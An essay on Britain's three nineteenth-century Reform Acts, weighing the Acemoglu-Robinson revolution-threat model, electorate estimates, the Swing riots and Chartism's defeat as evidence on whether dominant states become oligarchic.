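# Britain's widening of the vote during its nineteenth-century supremacy, as evidence on whether dominant states turn oligarchic

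## British supremacy, the three Reform Acts and the question they raise

Between 1832 and 1884 the British Parliament passed three Reform Acts that widened the franchise, the legal right to vote in parliamentary elections. About one man in eight could vote for the House of Commons, the elected chamber, before the first Act, and more than half could after the third. No woman could vote at either date. Over the same decades Britain led every rival in naval strength and industrial output, and no foreign power could force a new constitution on it.

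The politicians who passed the first Act came overwhelmingly from a small class of landowners, businessmen, lawyers and army officers, which the old rules had served well. Historians have long asked why these politicians and their successors extended the vote three times, and economists have more recently taken up the question. The answer also bears on the worry that dominant states turn oligarchic.

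### The claim under test

The worry is that a government far stronger than its rivals has less need of its own people. It can win wars without mass armies and withstand discontent at home, so the people lose leverage, meaning their ability to use revolt, strikes, tax refusal or refusal to serve to punish rulers who ignore them. On this view, rulers who no longer face that punishment concentrate power in fewer hands again. The state backslides, meaning it weakens or withdraws political rights its people already have.

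*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) presents part of this reasoning as a formal model, in which a rich elite governs and a poor majority can revolt. At the start of each period, both sides learn how much of the country's wealth would survive a revolution. The elite then decides whether to extend the vote and, if it does not, how heavily to tax itself to benefit the poor. In periods when a revolution would leave nothing worth seizing, the poor never attempt one, so the elite does best by not extending the vote and paying no tax.

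That result does not by itself establish the claim about dominant states, for two reasons. First, the danger in the model comes from inside the country, so the claim also needs the premise that superiority abroad weakens people's hold over their rulers at home. Second, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that voting rights can never be taken back once given, so their model covers an elite that refuses to share power but not one that later reclaims it.

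Britain widened the vote three times in fifty-two years while it was the dominant power, which refutes the claim that supremacy always concentrates power. A single case is only weak evidence against the claim that supremacy makes concentration more likely, since whatever moved British politicians may be absent from the next dominant state. The case's relevance also depends on whether supremacy made British rulers need their people less. Fleets and factories relied on sailors, taxpayers and workers. If supremacy left that dependence in place, the British case is evidence against the claim that dominant states turn oligarchic, but it does not test whether rulers who can do without their people create oligarchies.

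Looking only at the years when reform succeeded can also mislead, and Basu, Boix and colleagues (2022) criticise earlier studies for doing this in *Democratizing from Within*. Parliament voted down several reform plans between the mid-1820s and 1831, and the 1867 Act completed projects that Parliament had rejected less than a decade before. In the 1840s, hundreds of thousands of people signed the petitions of the Chartists, the working-class movement for the vote, and got nothing, whereas the 1884 Act passed without much popular pressure. Britain was the leading power throughout, so supremacy cannot by itself explain when reform came.

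Most men in Britain also had no vote to lose in 1831, so the country is a better test of whether a dominant state will share power than of whether it will take power back. Parliament could take it back, and in 1829 it took the vote from 200,000 small freeholders in Ireland. According to Hansard, the published record of parliamentary debates, Lord John Russell, who introduced the first Reform Bill for the government in March 1831, cited that measure as his precedent for abolishing seats. He argued that if Parliament could disfranchise Irish peasants, it could touch the privileges of English lords.

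### The Commons before 1832

Members of the Commons sat for two main kinds of constituency, counties and boroughs, which had different voting rules until 1884. A county seat covered a shire or part of one, and a borough seat covered a town or former town. England had 40 county constituencies, 202 boroughs and two universities (Aidt and Franck 2015, *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*), and most returned two members each. The rules had hardly changed in two centuries.

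In the counties, a man could vote if he owned freehold property worth forty shillings (£2) a year. In the boroughs, the rule depended on local custom (Salmon 2026, *Who could vote?*). Some boroughs gave the vote to every resident who paid local taxes. Others gave it to "potwallopers", householders who had their own hearth to boil a pot on, or to freemen, who gained that status by birth, marriage, apprenticeship or gift. In a few, the vote belonged to the occupiers of particular old plots of land. A labourer in one town could therefore have the vote while a prosperous merchant in the next did not.

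Parliamentary seats had not been redistributed as the population moved. Liverpool was the only large, growing industrial city outside London with its own members, while many medieval boroughs had shrunk to almost nothing. In a rotten borough, there were so few voters that a patron, usually a great landowner, could in effect choose the member, and elections were rarely contested. Peers controlled more than 200 such seats, according to research cited in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (Cox, Fresh and Saiegh, 2023). In contested elections, men voted in public and bribery was common.

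In a speech in 1831, Russell asked the Commons to imagine a foreigner who had heard of Britain's wealth, science and mechanical skill and came to see how so advanced a country chose its lawmakers. A guide would show this visitor a green mound that sent two members to Parliament, then a stone wall with three niches that sent two more, and then the great manufacturing towns of the north, which sent none. Scotland was worse. By Russell's figures, no more than 2,340 people elected all its county members. Russell used national success as an argument for reform, treating it as a standard that the Commons failed to meet.

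### What the three Acts changed

The 1832 Act, with companion measures for Scotland and Ireland, abolished the seats of the smallest boroughs and gave MPs to large towns. It also added one new voting qualification on top of the old borough customs. In every borough, a man could now vote if he owned or rented a building worth £10 a year, had held it for a year, had lived in the borough for six months, and had paid his local taxes and a shilling for registration. Anyone who had received poor relief in the past year could not vote, and Salmon notes that even a free vaccination might count against him. In the counties, the most important new voters were tenants who paid at least £50 a year in rent.

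Salmon (2025) estimates in *The 1832 Reform Act* that for every three new borough voters, at least one old voter dropped out of the electorate, mainly because the Act struck off non-resident voters. At Maldon in Essex, the electorate fell from over 3,000 to 716. The Act also restricted the new franchise to "male persons", the first time the law had explicitly limited the vote to men.

In 1867 Parliament introduced household suffrage in the boroughs, giving the vote to male heads of household who met residence and local-tax conditions, whatever their house was worth. Lodgers could also vote, but on stricter terms. The clause in the University of Pittsburgh's *Electoral Reform Bills* required a lodger to have been sole tenant for twelve months of the same rooms, worth £10 a year unfurnished, and to submit a claim. The counties kept a property test, now set at £12 a year, so men of the same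 class had different rights on either side of a boundary. William Gladstone, the Prime Minister who introduced the 1884 bill, gave the example of Glasgow's shipbuilders, as Hansard records. When the yards outgrew the city and moved down the Clyde, the men followed their work into the county and lost their votes.

Gladstone's bill ended that difference by extending the household and lodger votes to the counties. It also added a "service franchise" for men whose housing came with their job, such as farm servants. It covered England, Scotland and Ireland in a single law.

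In the table below, the increase for 1832 comes from Salmon, and the later electorates are figures Gladstone gave the Commons. His figure of five million was a forecast.

| Act | Who gained the vote | Electorate, United Kingdom | Share of adult men, from Basu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Boroughs: occupiers of property worth £10 a year. Counties: £50 tenants, some leaseholders and holders of land by custom | About 314,000 more | 11.8% to 17.4% |
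| 1867 | Boroughs: heads of household who paid local taxes, and £10 lodgers. Counties: £12 occupiers | 1,364,000 (1866) to 2,448,000 (after the last companion Act, 1869) | 33% |
| 1884 | Counties: heads of household and lodgers, as in the boroughs. Everywhere: men housed by their employers | About 3 million to about 5 million | About 55% |

The famous Act of 1832 widened the vote the least of the three, both in absolute numbers and in proportion, as Roy Jenkins points out in a passage from a biography of Gladstone on the Victorian Web. Most of the widening came in 1867 and 1884, so a theory that fits only the crisis of 1832 leaves most of it unexplained.

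### Why the figures differ

There was no register of voters before 1832, as the encyclopedia entry *Reform Acts* points out, so every figure for the earlier electorate is an estimate. Aidt and Franck give one estimate of 344,000, which counts only men who voted, and another of 410,000 to 450,000, which assumes that 20 to 30 per cent of the electorate did not vote. The size of the increase depends on which starting estimate is used. The Modern History Review has the electorate rising from 366,000 to 650,000, an increase of nearly four-fifths. Jenkins, for England and Wales, has 217,000 voters joining an existing 435,000, an increase of half. Their final totals are almost the same, so the difference comes from the starting figures.

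Some estimates also give the electorate as a share of the whole population rather than of adult men. Aidt and Franck put it at 2 to 3 per cent of the English population before the Act and 4 to 6 per cent after it. Men over twenty-one were only about a quarter of the population, so these figures need multiplying by roughly four to be comparable with those in the table. Confusion between the two measures may explain why an abstract by Basu and colleagues puts the electorate before 1832 at under 5 per cent of adult men, less than half the share in their 2022 paper.

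The most careful count of the electorate under the 1832 Act is in Spychal's *How many people could vote in the UK*, an article first published by the History of Parliament research project in February 2025. Spychal matched the official returns of registered voters to census data for every constituency. At the 1847 election, at most 16.6 per cent of the United Kingdom's adult men were on the register. Some men appeared more than once because they owned or rented property in several constituencies, and contemporaries put them at around a tenth of the names. Allowing for them reduces the share to about 15 per cent. The rate changed little between the mid-1830s and the mid-1860s, so the 1847 figure is a fair guide to what the Act achieved. It is somewhat below the 17.4 per cent in the table and the 18 per cent that Salmon gives.

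The national average hides large local differences. In 1847 the maximum was 20.8 per cent in England and 7.5 per cent in Ireland. It ranged from 2 per cent in County Mayo to 58 per cent in the Yorkshire borough of Beverley, where generous old voting customs survived. Even the uniform £10 rule had uneven effects because it depended on rents. It gave the vote to 25 per cent of men in Lambeth, in London, and 9 per cent in Stoke. The gap with Ireland remained wide after the 1867 reform. The British electorate almost doubled between the elections of 1865 and 1868, from 1,145,810 to 2,259,161 in Vision of Britain's *Total Electorate*, while the figures for the whole United Kingdom, including Ireland, rose by about four-fifths.

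The 1832 Act looks much less modest when measured by the number of people who cast a vote. The historian D. Beales's totals for England and Wales, on a University of Warwick page, rise from 74,638 in 1831 to 390,700 in 1832. This fivefold rise far exceeds any estimate of how many men gained the right to vote, and it probably owes much to the end of seats that were never contested. By 1835 the number had fallen to 272,946.

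The estimates differ less for the end of the period. LSE's *History of General Elections* gives the share of men still without a vote in 1885 as about 40 per cent, which would mean that about 60 per cent had one. Basu and colleagues put the share with a vote at 55 per cent.

### The rival explanations

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the elite extended the vote because of the threat of revolution, since the poor would not have trusted a promise to treat them better after the danger had passed. Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that most of the elite stood to gain even without a threat, because a wider electorate pushes politicians away from private favours and towards programmes that benefit people broadly. Others point to party rivalry, which Aidt and Franck summarise as factions within the elite expecting the new voters to support them. A fourth school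 holds that the governing class adopted liberal beliefs and came to think that extending the vote was right.

In the fifth explanation, rulers who cannot finance a project alone offer votes in exchange for taxes, military effort or settlement of a frontier. Cox and colleagues place their own account of 1832 near this family of theories. Gladstone came close to the same argument in 1884, using the American Civil War as his example. He told the Commons that the Union's exertions were possible only because every capable citizen there had a vote and a direct interest in the state, and that passing the bill would make "this strong nation stronger still". This is nearly the reverse of the claim under test, since it implies that a wide franchise strengthens even a country that is already ahead.

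Sceptics doubt that the wider vote needs much explaining. D. C. Moore argued that the tenant farmers who gained the vote in 1832 overwhelmingly voted with their landlords, willingly or not, so the Act strengthened the landed class. The distribution of seats lends this some support. Salmon points out that the Act gave 63 new members to industrial towns but also raised the number of English county members from 82 to 144. If Moore was right, a state can multiply its voters and remain an oligarchy, and the rise in the share of men who could vote, from one in eight to more than half, is weaker evidence than it looks against the claim that dominant states turn oligarchic.

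## The case that the vote was conceded to prevent revolution

An elite that fears revolt can send in troops or pay people not to rebel, without giving anyone the vote. Anyone who thinks fear drove the Reform Acts therefore has to explain why British politicians gave away votes, which are hard to take back, when they could have handed out money and stopped paying the following year. Acemoglu and Robinson built their model to answer this question.

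### Why votes and not money

They answer that the elite faces a commitment problem, because nothing binds it to keep a promise once the danger has passed. A crowd that could overthrow the government this year may have dispersed by next year. People in the crowd can foresee that any payments the government offers will stop when they go home, but the vote would let them set taxes themselves in later years, when they could no longer revolt.

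In the model, rich and poor earn income in proportion to their wealth. The government taxes everyone at the same rate and shares the proceeds equally, which moves money from rich to poor. The tax rate has a ceiling, above which people would switch their wealth to production at home, which earns less but cannot be taxed. In each period there is a probability, q, that conditions favour a revolt; otherwise there is no threat of one. A revolt always succeeds, and the poor then seize everything, but only a fraction, μ, of the country's wealth survives the fighting.

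As an example with invented numbers, suppose four-fifths of the people are poor. Each poor person has wealth of 1 and each rich person has wealth of 6, so average wealth is 2. A unit of wealth earns 1 in the market (A = 1) and 0.8 at home (B = 0.8), which caps the tax at 20 per cent. A revolt leaves 44 per cent of wealth intact (μ = 0.44). People value income next period at 90 per cent of the same income now, a discount factor of 0.9.

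| Outcome | Income of each poor person per period | Income of each rich person per period |
|---|---|---|
| The elite rules and pays nothing | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| The poor revolt | 0.44 × 2 ÷ 0.8 = 1.1 | 0 |
| The poor have the vote and set the highest tax | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 |

When conditions favour a revolt, the poor would rather revolt than go on as before, since 1.1 is more than 1.0. They would rather have the vote than revolt. The rich lose everything in a revolt, so they will give way, and they want to do it as cheaply as they can. Their cheapest option is to pay the poor while the danger lasts and then stop. At the highest possible tax, the poor get 1.2 in dangerous periods and 1.0 in quiet ones. Seen from a dangerous period, that is worth the same to them as a steady income of

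1.2 − 0.9 × (1 − q) × 0.2

where the last part is the value of the payments they expect to miss in quiet periods. If q is 0.05, the answer is about 1.03. That is less than the 1.1 they would get by revolting, so no temporary payment is large enough and the elite has to extend the vote. If q is 0.6, the answer is about 1.13, and the poor will take the money. The rich can then manage with a tax of about 16 per cent in dangerous periods and none at other times, which costs them about half as much as democracy. The switch from votes to money comes when q is about 0.44.

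Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites extend the vote when the threat of revolution is rare. If the threat is frequent, they can offer payments instead, because an elite that expects to be in danger again soon can be trusted to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state in the nineteenth century, while Britain and France, with weaker labour movements, got a wider franchise. The comparison is imperfect because, by their own account, all German men over twenty-five could vote after 1870. However, the German parliament could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled voting in the countryside.

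The argument also depends on the model's assumption that the vote is permanent. If the elite could take it back, a vote won in a dangerous period would be worth no more than a temporary payment: 1.2 until the danger passed and 1.0 afterwards. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that once people have the vote and have formed parties, it is difficult to shut them out again. They accept that coups happen, and their history of France includes the restrictions of 1850, which took the vote from 2.8 million men soon after France introduced universal male suffrage. Parliament's disfranchisement of Irish freeholders in 1829 is another exception. No later Parliament took back what the three Reform Acts gave, so the assumption fits Britain after 1832, but the model does not explain why those gains lasted.

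### The correction, and the problem of partial reform

In 2018 Acemoglu and Robinson issued a correction to their paper. According to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a published comment on it, the correction concerns Proposition 1, that a rare threat of revolution leads to a wider vote and a frequent one leads to payments. Acemoglu's *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9* (2026) presumably give the corrected result, with a middle range between the two outcomes.

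The middle range exists because the prospect of reform can keep people from revolting. If the poor expect to get the vote the next time conditions favour a revolt, they will accept a temporary payment now, and the elite does better by paying them and putting off reform. But if the elite always puts off reform, the poor stop expecting it and revolt. Since neither always granting reform nor always putting it off is sustainable, the elite in this range extends the vote only with some probability, and a revolution can break out.

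In the worked example, the middle range runs from a q of about 0.07 to the old threshold of 0.44, so reform is certain only if dangerous moments are very rare. The vote can still serve as a commitment, but the theory becomes harder to test, because over most of the range where it used to predict reform, it now allows for reform, delay or revolution.

A more serious difficulty in applying the model to the 1832 Act is that it does not allow for partial reform. Acemoglu and Robinson say in a footnote that giving the vote to only some of the people would be useless. Unless the poor become the majority of voters, they still cannot set taxes, and so they have no more reason than before to trust the elite. Yet the 1832 Act left more than four men in five without a vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that adding a middle class to the model would let it cover reform in stages.

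In November 1831, a writer in the *Poor Man's Guardian*, a newspaper that campaigned for reform, described how partial reform might work. The writer compared the government to a rich man who owes twenty men a sovereign each. They have no legal means of making him pay, so they pester him until he is worn out. He then picks the five who are strongest, cleverest and least in need, pays them in full, and asks them to keep the other fifteen away. The five represent the middle class and the fifteen the workers. Osborne (2017) reprints the article in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*.

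If that writer was right, the government was still conceding to a threat, but differently than in the model. It gave the vote to the people most capable of leading a revolt, to placate them, and offered nothing to the rest. That explanation fits the terms of the 1832 Act much better than a promise to the poor does. It also makes the Act weaker evidence that fear leads elites to share power widely, since the government needed to satisfy only its most dangerous opponents.

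### How the first Act passed

Most of the British evidence for the theory comes from the struggle over the first Act, which lasted fifteen months and could have failed several times. In November 1830 Earl Grey became Prime Minister at the head of the Whigs, a loose party led by aristocrats who favoured limited reform. The opposing Tories had governed for most of the previous 25 years, and their leaders opposed any reform of Parliament.

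On 22 March 1831 the Reform Bill passed its main vote in the Commons by 302 to 301. The government then lost a vote on a point of detail, and Grey asked King William IV to dissolve Parliament. The general election that followed, between April and June, was in effect a referendum on the Bill. Many Tories lost their seats, and in July the Commons approved a second version by 367 to 231.

The House of Lords, where the Tories had a majority, rejected that version on 7 October by 41 votes, and riots followed. Russell introduced a third version in December. The king agreed to create pro-reform peers if needed, and in April 1832 the Lords approved the Bill in principle by 184 to 175. On 7 May, however, the Tories defeated the government on an amendment. Grey asked for the new peers, the king refused, and Grey resigned.

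While the Duke of Wellington tried to form a Tory government, unrest spread through the industrial towns of the Midlands and the north, in a period known as the Days of May. Wellington gave up, Grey returned, and the king promised to create as many peers as were needed to pass the Bill. The Tory lords now faced losing their majority for good, and most stopped resisting. The Bill passed its last vote in the Lords by 106 to 22 on 4 June and became law three days later.

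The king changed his mind during the unrest, as the theory would predict. But the peers had a more immediate reason to give way, because the government was about to create enough new peers to outvote them. The crowds also included more than the poor. Aidt and Franck cite evidence that organisations of middle-class reformers and urban craftsmen, including Thomas Attwood's Birmingham Political Union, supported the riots of May 1832 and may have organised them. The middle class gained the vote from the Act, so this again looks more like the story of the five creditors than the model's revolt of the poor.

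### Did the Swing riots change votes?

Politicians' speeches are poor evidence of fear, because a reformer has reason to warn of revolution even if he doesn't expect one. Aidt and Franck instead tested whether people voted differently in places where they had more cause to fear revolution.

Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, farm labourers across much of southern and eastern England burned farmhouses and haystacks, smashed threshing machines, and extorted money and food from farmers and clergymen. Many of their victims received threatening letters signed by "Captain Swing", an invented avenger who gave the Swing riots their name. The riots were more alarming because a revolution in Paris had overthrown the French king in July 1830, and some people in Preston had since seen the tricolour, the flag of revolutionary France, carried down the high street. The Lord Lieutenant of Kent,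 the king's representative in the county, told the Home Office that the rioters wanted a revolution in England.

The riots peaked in November 1830, between two general elections. Most constituencies were small market towns surrounded by farmland, so some voters had seen the violence up close while others had only read about it. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within ten kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. The average was between nine and ten, but seventy constituencies had one riot or none. They then compared these counts with the share of each constituency's seats that the Whigs and Radicals won in 1831. The Radicals were a handful of MPs who wanted far more sweeping reform than the Whigs did. The comparison allowed for how each place had voted in 1826 and for differences in patronage, employment and prosperity.

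These reformers won an average of 43 per cent of seats in 1830 and 57 per cent in 1831. In the simplest estimates, the riots account for about half of the increase.

Such a comparison would mislead if labourers had rioted most in constituencies that were already turning towards the Whigs for some other reason. The first three riots broke out in the Kent village of Sevenoaks on 3 August 1830, and others followed along the main roads as labourers saw or heard what their neighbours had done. To avoid this problem, Aidt and Franck calculated the travel time from Sevenoaks to each constituency on the roads of 1830 and used it to predict how many riots each would have. Travel time does not depend on a constituency's politics, so if constituencies with more predicted riots swung further to the Whigs, the riots are the likely cause.

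This method assumes that distance from Sevenoaks affected the swing only through the riots. That assumption is questionable because Sevenoaks is close to London and political news travelled along the same roads as the riots, although Aidt and Franck do account for each constituency's connection to the capital.

The estimates based on travel time, and those that compare riot-hit constituencies with similar ones that were not hit, are two to five times as large as the simple estimates, which attribute about half of the Whigs' gain to the riots. Aidt and Franck conclude that the riots can explain the whole gain. But the largest estimates imply that the riots produced more than twice the gain, and that the Whigs would have lost ground without them. That is hard to believe of an election fought on a popular Bill, so the simple estimate seems a safer guide.

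Other checks make it likely that the effect is real. The riots do not predict how constituencies voted in 1830, before most of the violence. Unmeasured differences between constituencies could explain away the simple estimate only if they mattered two and a half times as much as all the measured ones.

The study is the best evidence that fear of disorder helped to pass the 1832 Act, but it shows that fear influenced voters and patrons, not the Whig leaders. Aidt and Franck note that the Whig leaders had wanted limited reform long before the riots, partly from conviction and partly because they expected property owners in the towns to support them. The riots helped them win the majority they needed.

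The rioters were not demanding the vote either. A royal commission examined 410 cases in 1834 and attributed 300 of them to low wages and unemployment, and the rest to agitators or beer shops. Fear of the labourers may still have led voters to support giving the vote to other people, if they reasoned that a modest reform would satisfy the radicals and leave the angry labourers without leaders.

### MPs and investors

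Aidt and Franck got a different result in a separate paper, which studied members of Parliament instead of voters. It examined what distinguished the MPs who supported the Bill in the roll call of 22 March 1831, which the government won by a single vote. Petitions and peaceful agitation counted for more than violence. Unrest in the towns had some influence on MPs, but unrest in the countryside did not. In Aidt and Franck's data on the 244 constituencies, petitions for reform outnumbered petitions against it by more than six to one.

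The findings about MPs and voters can both be true. The MPs who voted in March 1831 had been elected the previous summer, and a voter who had seen a neighbour's haystacks burn could do nothing about the Bill until the election that spring. But the roll call is hard to square with the theory, because a petition is not a revolt. A defender of the theory could reply that a mass petition shows the government how many people might join a revolt if it refused. That is reasonable, but if every large display of public opinion counts as a threat of revolution, it is hard to imagine a popular reform that would count against the theory.

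Investors' fears are easier to measure because they had money at stake. In a 2015 study, Dasgupta and Ziblatt followed the yield on consols, British government bonds with no fixed repayment date, around all three Reform Acts and two failed Chartist campaigns. Investors demand a higher yield when they think a government is in danger. Yields rose before reform and fell after it, as the theory predicts. They also fell after the government put down the Chartists, so repression reassured investors as well. The financial press of the time worried about deadlock in Parliament as much as about unrest. Investors who feared deadlock would have welcomed any settlement, whether or not a revolution was likely.

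Evidence from other countries favours this explanation but does not settle the British case. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), issued when Acemoglu and Robinson shared the prize with Simon Johnson, cites strong evidence that democratic reforms follow temporary economic downturns and are more likely after large-scale popular mobilisation. But mobilisation can be peaceful, so this evidence does not distinguish fear of revolt from respect for public opinion. Acemoglu is more cautious in the 2026 lectures, where he says that some evidence is consistent with the theory but that "much remains to be done".

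### What Grey meant by "revolution"

Acemoglu and Robinson begin their history of the British reforms by quoting Grey as telling Parliament, when he introduced the reform in 1831, that its principle was to prevent the necessity of revolution. Osborne checked the quotation against Hansard and found that it joins remarks from two different occasions.

Grey said, "The principle of my reform is, to prevent the necessity for revolution" on 22 November 1830, in his first speech as Prime Minister, before there was a Bill. Acemoglu and Robinson place before it a sentence in which Grey declares himself as firmly opposed as anyone to universal suffrage, annual parliaments and the secret ballot. That sentence comes from the *Poor Man's Guardian* a year later and does not appear in Hansard, although Grey expressed similar views in Parliament.

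Osborne's main objection is that Acemoglu and Robinson take "revolution" to mean an uprising, when Grey meant a complete change in the electoral system, including universal suffrage. On Osborne's reading, Grey hoped that a modest reform would satisfy the public and make anything larger unnecessary. The sentences around the quotation support this reading. Grey had just said that anyone who rejected a moderate reform must "expect revolution and not reform", which makes most sense if he was comparing a drastic change to the constitution with a limited one.

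Osborne is probably right about that sentence, but Grey could still have feared disorder. Earlier in the same speech he said that Parliament had to regain the people's confidence to keep the country safe and preserve the government. The corrected date also places the speech in the month when the Swing riots were at their height. Acemoglu and Robinson also quote the historian Frank Darvall, who in 1934 described the Act as a measure to "stave off any further threat of revolution" by giving votes to the middle classes.

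Grey's position is hard to fit into the model for reasons beyond the dispute over a single word. In the model, the elite prevents a revolt by letting the poor control taxation, whereas Grey wanted to satisfy enough people to keep the poor from ever controlling it. According to the *Poor Man's Guardian*, he said his aim was "not to favour, but to put an end to such hopes and projects".

### The later Acts and the use of force

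The theory might still explain 1867 and 1884, when the vote reached large numbers of working men. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that Russell tried several times in the 1850s to extend the franchise, and failed because most MPs saw no need for it. In their view, a sharp economic downturn and the riots in London's Hyde Park in July 1866 had changed MPs' minds by 1867. They think disorder also led to the 1884 Act.

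Politicians encouraged some of the unrest of these years. Aidt and Franck note that organised groups encouraged it to influence the government, and that in 1884 Radical and Liberal leaders organised protests to put pressure on their Whig allies. Protests called by politicians who already wanted reform are weak evidence that fear caused the reform.

If the poor gained real power from these Acts, they should also have used it to tax the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson cite estimates of income inequality in England and Wales, measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1. It rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 in 1901. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927. These figures fit the argument better for the later Acts than for the first, since incomes were far more unequal in 1871 than before the 1832 Act.

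Even for the later period, it is uncertain whether widening the vote reduced inequality. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute part of the fall in inequality to the growing number of skilled workers. Acemoglu's lectures describe more recent cross-country research, which finds that democracies raise more tax but have little or no effect on inequality.

The original model also leaves out force. Acemoglu adds it in the lectures by letting the elite pay to make a revolt impossible whenever conditions favour one. In the worked example, when q is 0.05 and force is not an option, money fails and the elite has to extend the vote. Once force is allowed, the rich would do better to use it unless it cost them more than about nine-tenths of their income in each dangerous period. Democracy costs them 0.8 in every period for ever, while force costs them something only when the danger returns, which is seldom.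 The rarity of the threat is also why the poor reject money.

Fear of revolution therefore leads the rich to extend the vote only where force is extremely expensive or likely to fail. Greater inequality does not necessarily help the poor win the vote. It makes revolt more attractive to them, but it also gives the rich more to lose from democracy, so they will spend more on repression. In 1830 the Whig government used troops to put down the Swing riots, and most farm labourers had to wait until 1884 for the vote.

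## Chartism's defeat and the growth of policing

The Chartists' failure suggests that fear of revolt was not enough to win people the vote. At its height their movement had the support of three million people in a population of about 18.5 million, according to the overview essay *Chartism*, and some of them took up arms. They campaigned through a decade of poverty and unrest that ended with revolutions across Europe. Parliament still refused them the vote, and the share of men who had it barely changed between the mid-1830s and the mid-1860s.

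### The petitions and the risings

Chartism took its name from the People's Charter, a draft Act of Parliament published in 1838 by the London Working Men's Association, a group of artisans. The Charter's six main points were votes for all men over 21, a secret ballot, constituencies of equal size, pay for MPs, an end to the rule that MPs must own property, and a general election every year.

Chartists sent Parliament three national petitions. The figures below come from UK Parliament's *1839 Chartist Petition*, *1842 and 1848 Chartist Petitions* and *1848 Chartist Petition*.

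| Petition | Signatures | Commons vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1839 | 1,280,000 | 46 for, 235 against |
| 1842 | 3.3 million | 49 for, 287 against |
| 1848 | About 5.7 million claimed, just under 2 million counted | 17 for, 222 against |

According to History of Parliament's *The 1842 Chartist Petition* (2018), the 1842 motion was only for MPs to hear the petitioners' case in person. About a third of the adult population had signed the petition.

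*What Did Chartism Petition For* (Chase, 2019) shows from Chartist speeches and newspapers that few Chartists expected a petition to succeed by itself. Feargus O'Connor, the most popular Chartist leader, told delegates in 1839 that "a million of petitions would not dislodge a single troop of dragoons". But the law, which restricted political agitation, allowed meetings to organise petitions, and collecting signatures brought in recruits. In the Devon town of Tavistock, canvassers called at almost every house and collected 1,366 signatures, in a borough that had 247 voters in 1832.

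Some Chartists had reached the same conclusion. Riots broke out in Birmingham in July 1839, and in November Chartists in South Wales staged an armed rising at Newport. Smaller risings followed in Sheffield and Bradford. A court sentenced the three leaders of the Newport rising to death for high treason, but the government reduced the sentence to transportation for life to a penal colony. More people signed an 1841 petition for their pardon than had signed the national petition of 1839.

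The 1842 petition weighed about 305 kilograms and would not fit through the doors of the Commons, even after workmen tried to take the doorframe apart. Unlike the first petition, it included a threat: "Where representation is denied, taxation ought to be resisted." That summer, during a depression, as many as 500,000 workers went on strike against wage cuts, and many also demanded the Charter. Soldiers and special constables (civilians sworn in as temporary police) put the strikes down. At least ten people died, and the authorities arrested more than 1,500 in north-west England alone. The strikers stopped the wage cuts but did not get the vote. In November a writer in *Blackwood's*, a leading Tory magazine, declared that democracy "must be trampled on" (quoted in Gurney 2025, *The Chartist Revolution*).

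### The government's preparations in April 1848

In February 1848 a revolution in Paris overthrew the French king, and others followed across Europe. The Chartists called a mass meeting for 10 April on Kennington Common, south of the Thames, and planned to march from there to Parliament with their third petition. The government allowed the meeting but banned the march.

Past Tense's *10th April 1848 the Chartists vs the State* (2018) reprints the historian John Saville's 1987 account of the government's preparations. The government had 7,122 soldiers in London, 1,231 army pensioners, just over 4,000 police and about 85,000 special constables. At the time, the Spectator reported 170,000 special constables, twice Saville's figure. Soldiers with sandbags and guns held the roof of the Bank of England. Most of the other troops waited out of sight near the bridges, because ministers wanted the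 police to face the crowd and feared that bloodshed would create martyrs.

Railways and the telegraph helped the government. It brought troops to London by rail, according to the Kennington Chartist Project's *Kennington 1848* (2018), and a railway director housed 600 of them at Nine Elms station. The government also took over the national telegraph system for the week. Ministers also wanted new legal powers, and Hansard records the Commons debating a Crown and Government Security Bill on the day of the meeting.

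The meeting was smaller than the government had feared. Military observers put the crowd on the Common at 23,000 at most. In a letter to Queen Victoria, reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Kennington Common Mass Meeting*, Lord John Russell, now Prime Minister, put it at 12,000 to 15,000 and called the meeting "a complete failure". O'Connor persuaded people to go home, and a few delegates took the petition to Parliament in cabs. A Commons committee then reported that many signatures were false, though Chase thinks the petition's critics almost certainly exaggerated its faults.

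The movement kept growing in the industrial north after that day, until the police made mass arrests in late summer. By 1852, Chartists could collect only 11,834 signatures. The arrests were only part of the reason, since the economy also recovered in the late 1840s and boomed in the 1850s. Roberts (2014), in *Out of Chartism into Liberalism*, describes how an older generation of historians put the decline down to this recovery, which reduced unemployment and eased social tensions.

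### Can the threat theory survive Chartism?

One defence of the theory is that the Chartists never had a realistic chance of overthrowing the government. Gurney, who sympathises with them, calls the risings of 1839 and 1840 "poorly organised, short-lived" and peripheral to the movement. In Saville's account, ministers took the danger of 1848 seriously but never doubted they had enough force to deal with it. Acemoglu and Robinson's original model assumes that revolts always succeed, so it does not predict concessions to a movement that would lose.

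But the Chartists look weak partly because they lost, and they lost partly because the government prepared so thoroughly. Investors saw at least some danger, since the yield on government bonds fell once the government had put the Chartists down. The case therefore counts against the simple theory, in which large-scale unrest brings the vote, but is compatible with Acemoglu's later version, in which the elite can pay for force. The theory needs to explain why force was cheap for the British government in 1848.

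Chartism failed largely because the 1832 Act had separated the middle class from the workers. Many Chartists believed that middle-class reformers had used working people to frighten Parliament in 1832, then abandoned them after winning the vote for themselves. In 1848 shopkeepers and businessmen volunteered in large numbers as special constables. The British ambassador in Paris had repeatedly told London that the French king fell because the middle class deserted him. Britain's middle class stayed loyal, much as the *Poor Man's Guardian* had predicted in 1831.

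This supports the newspaper's narrower version of the threat theory, in which the government makes concessions only to its most dangerous opponents. But the vote was probably not the only reason the middle class stayed loyal. Chartist speeches about armed risings frightened property owners, whether or not they could vote. The *Nonconformist*, a radical newspaper hostile to the aristocracy, said that middle-class volunteers had turned out against the threat of violence and "not against the principles of the Charter".

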